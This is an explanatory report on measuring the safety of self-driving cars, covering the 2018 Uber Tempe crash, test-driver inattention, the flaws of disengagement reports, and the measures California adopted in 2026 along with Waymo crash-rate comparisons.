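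Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its standard emergency braking would have avoided the collision in 17. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figure might have been lower.

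#### How much time the driver had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The lower figure is measured from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact, and the upper figure from the first radar detection. Both seem to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, which is cautious because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. Under the time condition above, with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured at the site, the driver could have started braking about 2.6 seconds after leaving the curve and still stopped in time.

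The test driver looked up about a second before impact. At 43 mph, the car had to start braking 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, so she couldn't have stopped it even with an instant reaction. The alert came 0.8 seconds after she looked up.

Video showed that she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

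#### What the usual figures would have shown

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same driver that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That is slow by the standards of the California reports, but the delay caused no harm. A disengagement count for the trip up to the crash would have included at most this one event, and it couldn't have included failures she didn't notice. A driver who watches a screen starts fewer takeovers than one who watches the road, so her inattention would, if anything, have made Uber's disengagement rate look better.

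The reaction time for the crash itself is even more misleading. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, so her reaction time, measured from the alert to manual control, would have been 0.18 seconds. That would be one of the fastest responses in any company's report. Although the trip ended in a death, her mean reaction time for this and the earlier takeover would be a respectable-looking 1.6 seconds.

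### Why attention falls as failures become rarer

The NTSB attributed the Tempe driver's distraction to automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully once it has proved reliable. It cited studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. After each uneventful hour, a driver has more reason to believe that watching isn't necessary, and a glance at a phone usually has no consequences. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

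Disengagement rates suggest how rare failures can become. At an average of 25 mph and Nuro's 2025 rate of one disengagement per 646 miles, a test driver would have one about every 26 hours. At Waymo's rate of one per 19,234 miles, the interval is about 770 hours, or roughly six months of six-hour shifts. Drivers also take over for routine reasons that companies don't report, which gives them practice with the controls but much less practice at spotting when a car is about to make a dangerous mistake.

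Better software can still reduce crashes even if drivers supervise it less well. If dangerous failures become ten times rarer, crashes return to their old level only when drivers miss ten times as large a share of those failures. A driver who used to miss 1% would have to miss 10%, which is possible for someone who spends a third of the time looking down.

Complacency may not be the right explanation for the Tempe crash. The television show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the test driver's attention didn't simply fade during the trip. She was breaking a rule she knew about. Other drivers also broke Uber's phone policy. The company identified 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, although it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Whether the cause is complacency or misconduct, a company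 has to find out what its drivers are doing before there is a crash.

Reaction times from California are weaker evidence of complacency. They correlated only weakly with mileage. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi looked for effects of trust and experience in the 2014 to 2017 data and reported no statistically significant correlation for either Waymo or Mercedes-Benz.

### Evidence that a driver is supervising well

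Uber's rules for test drivers were sensible on paper. They banned phones and required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Training lasted three weeks and included dummies crossing the road away from crosswalks, and every car had a camera facing the driver. Rules alone don't show what drivers did, so a reader judging a test programme also needs records of their behaviour.

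The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on test drivers the same month the NTSB adopted its report. AVSC (2019) covers all four safeguards below. The guidance is voluntary, and the companies that helped write it run such tests themselves, so it is more useful as a list of things to ask about than as proof of good practice.

#### Gaze monitoring

Gaze records are the most direct evidence of whether a test driver will take over in time, and they would have revealed the problem in Tempe before the crash. AVSC recommends monitoring every test driver, with either real-time warnings or regular reviews of the recordings. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when a driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

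The number of long glances away from the road is a more useful measure than the average time spent looking at the road. In the 40 mph example, a driver who looks down for 2 seconds just as a hazard appears 4 seconds ahead has 2 seconds left. Braking takes 1.3 seconds, which leaves 0.7 seconds to notice the hazard, understand it, decide what to do and act. AVSC's recommendation on monitoring doesn't state how long a glance may last, so a company should explain the limit it uses and report how often drivers exceed it.

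It also matters how the company chooses which videos to review. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation and couldn't document how many checks it had made, so nobody can calculate a rate from its 18 recorded violations. A random sample with a known number of hours would solve this. Even a perfect gaze record has limits, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

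#### Two-person crews

In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut its test crews from two people per car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log events. Cruise was using two, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining person more to do, since the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The second person could have spotted a hazard and served as a reminder to pay attention. Uber returned to two-person crews when it resumed testing in December 2018.

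AVSC recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. The case for this is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning about the Tempe crash than on measurements of crews. The benefit also depends on what the second person does. Someone who spends the trip typing notes on a laptop isn't watching the road, so a company should state who is responsible for watching it and when.

#### Shift limits

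AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every 2 hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers and points to the rules for pilots, lorry drivers and train crews. Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a compulsory break after at most 4.5 hours. It later cut the limit to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 hours.

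Even good data on working hours can't replace missing records of where drivers were looking. Breaks probably reduce fatigue, but they wouldn't have prevented the Tempe crash, because the driver had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired.

#### Planted failures

A company can also create a failure on purpose and see whether the driver catches it. AVSC recommends this as part of training on closed courses and rules it out on public roads, where a missed failure could kill someone. The company should report the number of tests, the number of misses and the slowest responses. If drivers catch all of 60 planted failures, the upper bound for a count of zero means the true miss rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tests without a miss.

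The planted failures should include some that give no alert, such as a car that doesn't slow for a dummy in its path, because responding to an alarm is easier than noticing a failure without one. Even so, drivers on a closed course expect trouble, so their results show what they can do when alert. The Tempe driver might have passed such a test and still watched television on the road. Planted failures should therefore be combined with gaze records, which show whether drivers are using the skill that was tested.

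Ordinary takeovers can provide similar evidence if the company records how much time was left when the driver acted and how close the car then came to a collision. A growing share of late takeovers would be a warning about supervision, even if there were fewer disengagements and all of them ended safely.

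## Choosing safety measures to use instead

California replaced disengagement reports in 2026 with several other measures. Each has to meet the same four criteria as a disengagement count: it must be counted consistently, be linked to harm, predict that harm successfully and be hard to manipulate.

### How California came to drop the reports

Until late 2025, California was moving towards collecting more disengagement data. According to the legislative tracker Legiplex, a 2024 bill, AB 3061, would have required companies to report collisions and disengagements in automated mode to the DMV from 31 July 2025. As Legiplex summarises it, the bill wasn't limited to testing, so it would have covered the paid services that the annual reports left out. The bill did not become law, but the DMV was already working on its own draft, which changed disengagement reports from annual to monthly. San Francisco's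 transport agency welcomed this change (SFMTA, 2024).

The California DMV's (2025) formal proposal, published in April 2025, also widened the definition of a disengagement. Companies would have had to report any deactivation made "when the autonomous vehicle test driver determines it to be appropriate", apart from planned tests and stops at the edge of the permitted area. They could no longer have left out takeovers that a simulation showed to be harmless. In each report, they would have had to identify the vehicle and its software version and give a cause from a fixed list that included perception, prediction and motion planning.

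This would have fixed several faults in the old data. Researchers could have compared causes across companies and checked whether a bad month followed a software release. But the count would have included even more harmless takeovers and depended more on what companies told their drivers.

According to the DMV's 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, asked the department to drop disengagement reports entirely. The group argued that the metric had no standard meaning, that companies would over-report routine events, and that the reports could discourage test drivers from stepping in. Other companies commented that disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the measures in the proposal.

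In December 2025 the California DMV accepted these arguments and replaced disengagements with a narrower category, system failures. In its final explanation, the department said that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also said the old rule covered precautionary and routine interventions, which describes its own abandoned draft much better than the rule that had been in force. The Alliance had also called the proposed reports on hard braking and stopped vehicles too broad, but the DMV narrowed them rather than dropping them.

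The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. They require these reports:

| Measure | Which vehicles | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Cars with a test driver, and Level 3 cars in public use | The driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Hard braking | Test cars, with or without a driver | The system brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more |
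| Immobilisation | Driverless cars | The car stops in a travel lane and can't continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely |
| Notice of noncompliance | Any car in automated mode | A police officer alleges a traffic violation |
| Crash report | All automated vehicles | A crash in California that the company must also report to the federal regulator |

Companies must also report their miles, monthly for testing and quarterly for vehicles in public use. Including public use closes the largest gap in the old reports, which covered only testing.

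The rules took effect on the day the state adopted them, according to TÜV Rheinland's regulatory notice *USA* (2026). The requirements for system failures, braking, immobilisations and test miles started 120 days later, on 26 August. The last disengagement reports cover testing only through November 2025, so neither set of data covers the almost nine months in between. It is also too early to know whether any of the new measures predicts crashes, so for now a reader can judge them only on the other three tests.

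### When the software works but drives badly

Suppose a test car turning left miscalculates the speed of an oncoming van, even though every sensor and computer is working as designed. The test driver brakes and prevents a crash. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the driver to take over, but the new rule requires the company to report it only if the driver was responding to a system failure.

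The California DMV's *Express Terms*, as revised in January 2026, defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably and continuously handling its share of the "dynamic driving task". This task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres.

The misjudged turn arguably counts. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the permitted causes include software issues and the actions of other road users. A system that can't judge the speed of a van isn't driving reliably. But a company could answer that one poor decision is not a malfunction and that the car could have kept driving afterwards. The DMV's explanation supports this narrower reading. In it, the DMV contrasts system failures with "operational decisions or conservative safety practices" and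 emphasises that a takeover for any reason other than a system failure doesn't count.

Many takeovers made because the software was driving badly will therefore probably go unreported, and these may matter most. In Google's first report, all 13 simulated contacts came from the 69 takeovers that drivers started, not the 272 failures that the system detected. On the narrow reading, the new measure would count those 272 failures but could leave out every takeover that had prevented a contact.

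SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but it said the new term seemed entirely subjective, calling it "deeply problematic" and possibly worse than the old one. The DMV addresses inconsistent reporting with a standard template and a data dictionary that defines each field and its units. San Francisco asked to see the templates before the rules became final because the public hadn't been able to review them. A template can standardize how companies write dates, but it would need to include examples of misjudged turns to settle whether they count as malfunctions.

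The January text requires companies to report every system failure, even if a simulation predicts a favourable outcome. This should make the new measure harder to manipulate in one respect, but companies can still leave out an event by deciding that it wasn't a system failure.

The reports also contain less detail than the April 2025 draft would have required. They give the time, location and cause, but not the vehicle, its software version or who started the takeover. Nobody will be able to use them to repeat Hong and colleagues' vehicle-by-vehicle analysis of the old reports. Anyone judging a test programme should ask the company for separate counts of system failures and of takeovers in which the system was working but the driver had to prevent something dangerous.

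### Hard braking

Hard braking is the easiest of the new measures to count consistently, because a computer can apply the threshold without anyone judging the cause. A car braking at exactly 5 m/s² takes 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, or about 7 mph. Drivers don't usually brake that hard in ordinary traffic.

The report also includes the type of object the system was braking for, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. If the car started to brake 20 metres from a van and the gap was closing at 10 m/s, it had 2 seconds before impact. A company whose cars often brake that late has a problem even if they never crash. The object can also be reported as "no recognized object", which could reveal cars that brake hard for nothing and risk being hit from behind.

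Hard braking is less clearly linked to harm. A car may brake hard because a child ran into the road, or because it approached a crossing too fast. SFMTA supported the measure as an early sign of crash risk but pointed out that the same event can show either excellent or unduly risky driving. The measure also counts only braking by the automated system, so if the car fails to see the child and the test driver brakes, the event isn't counted. A system that misses hazards could therefore have a better braking record than one that notices them late.

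A company can reduce its count of hard-braking events by making its cars anticipate trouble and slow down earlier, which would be a real improvement. It could also reduce the count by making them brake more gently in emergencies, which would lengthen their stopping distance. From 35 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 17 metres, while one braking at 4.9 m/s², just under the threshold for hard braking, needs 25. Braking counts should therefore appear next to crash counts, so that a company can't present fewer hard stops as progress if its cars are crashing more often.

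San Francisco objected mainly to the speed threshold for braking reports. The April 2025 draft covered all public roads, but the final rule covers only those with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. San Francisco has virtually no such roads apart from freeways. SFMTA therefore expected almost no braking reports from the city, even though it had seen more automated driving than anywhere else in the state. SFMTA asked the DMV to at least include braking for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users on slower streets.

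The DMV kept the limit, arguing that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads and that reports of harmless braking could mislead the public. The first reason makes sense for rear-end collisions, but pedestrians are in more danger on city streets because people don't walk on freeways. According to research cited by SFMTA, people hit at speeds below 35 mph have up to a 25% risk of death. The measure as adopted may be useful for highway driving, but it can't show whether a robotaxi drives safely around pedestrians in San Francisco.

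### Stopped cars and police notices

A driverless car that can't find a way to continue may stop in the road. Counting these immobilisations measures a problem that disengagement reports weren't designed to capture. SFMTA describes firefighters arriving at an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and finding as many as five or six automated vehicles lined up nearby. The firefighters couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay still, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

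Immobilisations mostly cause delay and obstruction, so they are a poor proxy for crashes. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may block many ambulances without hitting anyone. Its maker could reduce the count by having the car keep going when unsure, which might be more dangerous. The rate is still useful because these stops directly affect people in a city, and the reports record whether a car was blocking emergency vehicles or standing on railway tracks.

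Companies also have some room to decide what counts as an immobilisation. San Francisco objected that they could dispute whether a lane was "active", or treat a car waiting for remote help as still able to continue. SFMTA suggested that such a wait could last 10, 20 or 30 minutes without producing a report. City staff had sometimes waited as long as 90 minutes for a company to send someone. A count of immobilisations should therefore include the length of each one, which the rules require. Readers could also compare the count with the fire department's own records.

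The advantage of police notices is that someone outside the company decides when to write one. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. These notices can cover violations such as running a red light, which is clearly linked to crashes even when the junction is empty.

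However, the number of notices depends on how many officers are watching and how hard the notices are to write. SFMTA warned that officers might have to return to the station to finish the form because it relies on a written narrative. It also asked the DMV to collect citations from speed and red-light cameras, which would be more consistent, but the December 2025 revision didn't include them. A company may have few notices because its cars obey traffic laws or because it operates where the police are busy with other things. The notices are more useful for investigating individual cases than for ranking companies by their rate of notices.

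### Crash reports and the miles to divide them by

Crash reports need less justification than the other measures because a crash is itself the harm. Companies must now send the DMV the same report they send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. If NHTSA withdraws its reporting order, California will continue to apply the June 2025 version, so the state will still receive crash data.

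A crash count also needs a suitable mileage figure. Companies must report the latitude and longitude of system failures, braking events and immobilisations to four decimal places, or about 11 metres. But they don't have to report where in California they drove their miles, and they break test miles down by vehicle and permit type. A researcher could therefore map every system failure in San Francisco but couldn't calculate the rate per mile there. The old disengagement reports had a similar flaw.

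In June 2025, SFMTA (2025) asked the DMV to require mileage by county, and by city for cities of more than 500,000 people, with state and interstate highways reported separately. The December revision left this out, and SFMTA noted that the DMV didn't mention it in its explanation. The change would require little extra work from companies, since their cars record where they drive, and it would make the data more useful than adding another category of event would. SFMTA also urged the DMV to keep publishing the reports. Under the new rules, companies can mark parts of their submissions as confidential business information if they justify it, so outsiders may see less than the DMV does.

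### Which measure suits which stage

While a test driver is in the car, its crash rate measures how safely the car and driver perform together. Deciding whether to remove the driver requires three kinds of evidence about how the car would perform alone.

A company can estimate how often its driving system would have hit something by replaying takeovers in simulation without the driver's intervention. These replays cover misjudged turns that reports of system failures may leave out. The company should report how many takeovers it replayed, how severe each simulated contact was, and the results of any checks on the simulator.

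Replays can miss system failures, such as a broken wire or a frozen computer. For each type of fault, the company should show that the car can come to a safe stop by itself, because there will soon be no driver to take over. A falling failure rate is encouraging, but a rare fault that leaves a driverless car out of control is worse than a common one that makes it pull over.

Records of test-driver supervision show whether the other two counts are complete. An inattentive driver, like the one in the Tempe crash, takes over less often, so the company has fewer takeovers to replay and reports fewer failures.

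California also requires companies to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying them. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These distances are too short to establish a crash rate. If a fleet drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on its rate is 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles. That is about 30 times the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers. Even 500,000 miles without a crash gives an upper bound about three times the human rate.

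The minimum distance can reveal a car that is clearly unready, but most of the case for deployment needs other evidence. The rules require a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. SFMTA objected that the April 2025 draft set no metrics or thresholds that a safety case had to meet. The DMV says that several recognised approaches to safety exist and that it didn't want to prescribe one. That is reasonable for engineering methods, but it leaves the public without a figure that would count as failing. A company could set one by stating in advance how many simulated contacts per million miles would stop it from removing the driver.

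Once the cars drive without anyone inside to take over, crash rates become the main measure, and 2 million miles can be enough to show a large difference from human drivers. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* puts the human rate at 4.4 crashes per million miles for passenger cars. Suppose a driverless fleet's true rate is 68% lower, at 1.4. In 2 million miles it would have about three crashes, while human drivers would have nearly nine. The 95% interval for a count of three reaches up to 8.8, so three crashes would be just few enough to show that the fleet was better. The fleet would have about a 70% chance of a count that low. Comparing injury rates takes more miles, and comparing death rates takes hundreds of millions.

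Until the fleet has driven that far, the company can compare how often its cars crash with how often its simulations predicted they would. If the simulations predicted one contact per 200,000 miles and the driverless cars have one per 50,000, the simulator was wrong and the company should put drivers back in the cars.

### The 2026 comparison of Waymo with human drivers

Automated-vehicle companies report trivial contacts that many human drivers don't, so a fair comparison of crash rates has to allow for the difference. To do this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports one by one in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that car insurers fund.

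Researchers used the federal reports for Level 4 vehicles to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each driverless crash to the police. They judged 22% of all Level 4 crash involvements to be police-reportable or possibly so, and two-thirds of these happened in driverless operation. They then divided Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes by its miles and compared this rate with police-reported crashes per mile for human drivers in the same areas and years.

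| Driverless Waymo vehicles | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle running into the back of the Waymo | 40% lower |

The last row is the most surprising, given how common rear-end collisions were in the early California record. According to these figures, other drivers now run into driverless Waymos less often than they run into one another.

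The result depends on the coders' judgement, but it would hold even if they made substantial errors. Waymo's rate is 68% below the human rate, so it would have to roughly triple to match it. If the 22% police-reportable share also applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, the true share would have to be nearly 70% to eliminate the advantage.

Some of the remaining biases probably understate Waymo's advantage, and others overstate it. Teoh and colleagues asked which crashes a person would have reported, but the human data include only crashes that people did report. Many go unreported, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's real advantage larger. But companies wrote the narratives that the coders read, and a company has no reason to make a crash sound serious. Matching by area and year also doesn't guarantee that Waymo's cars drove on the same streets, at the same hours or in the same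 weather as the human drivers.

The study counts police-reportable crashes, most of which don't kill anyone. A car could be much better at avoiding ordinary collisions and no better at avoiding the rare fatal one, so a 68% reduction in crashes doesn't show that deaths would fall. Teoh and colleagues warn that coding narratives by hand can't continue as the number of incidents grows. Better national data on crashes and mileage would make the comparison easier to repeat.

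Waymo also publishes its own crash data on a public safety portal. SFMTA credits the portal with distinguishing between driving environments and including crash dates and locations that NHTSA redacts from the federal reports. Outsiders can therefore check more of Waymo's claims with the portal than with the disengagement reports.

### Why the result doesn't transfer

Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied. Another company's cars have different sensors, software and rules for when to stop, so neither Waymo's crash rate nor the 68% figure is evidence about their safety. Crash rates have differed widely between companies before. From 2015 to 2019, Cruise's test cars crashed 4.4 times as often per mile as Waymo's, although the two firms were the leading developers in California and did some of their testing in the same city.

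The same company's result can also change when it moves to a new city, even if its software stays the same. In this invented example, a fleet is much better than human drivers on dry roads but worse in snow:

| Crashes per million miles | Dry roads | Snow | City with 5% of miles in snow | City with 30% of miles in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless fleet | 1 | 8 | 1.35 | 3.1 |
| Human drivers | 4 | 6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
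| Fleet compared with human drivers | 75% lower | 33% higher | 67% lower | 33% lower |

The fleet's advantage halves in the second city because it drives in snow more often there. The 67% figure from the first city would therefore overstate the advantage in the second. Trams, steep hills, unfamiliar road markings or different local driving habits could have a similar effect. The human rate also varies between cities, so a company needs a new benchmark for each one.

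If a company has done well in several cities, it is reasonable to expect it to do well in another with similar streets and weather, but less so in one that gets heavy snow. But the company has to check, and the official minimum test distance is too short for that. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires 25,000 test miles before a company with ordinary cars can change the operating conditions on its deployment permit, for example by adding a new area. At the human rate of 4.4 crashes per million miles, that distance would produce 0.11 crashes on average. A fleet that crashed ten times as often would have a one-in-three chance of completing it without a crash.
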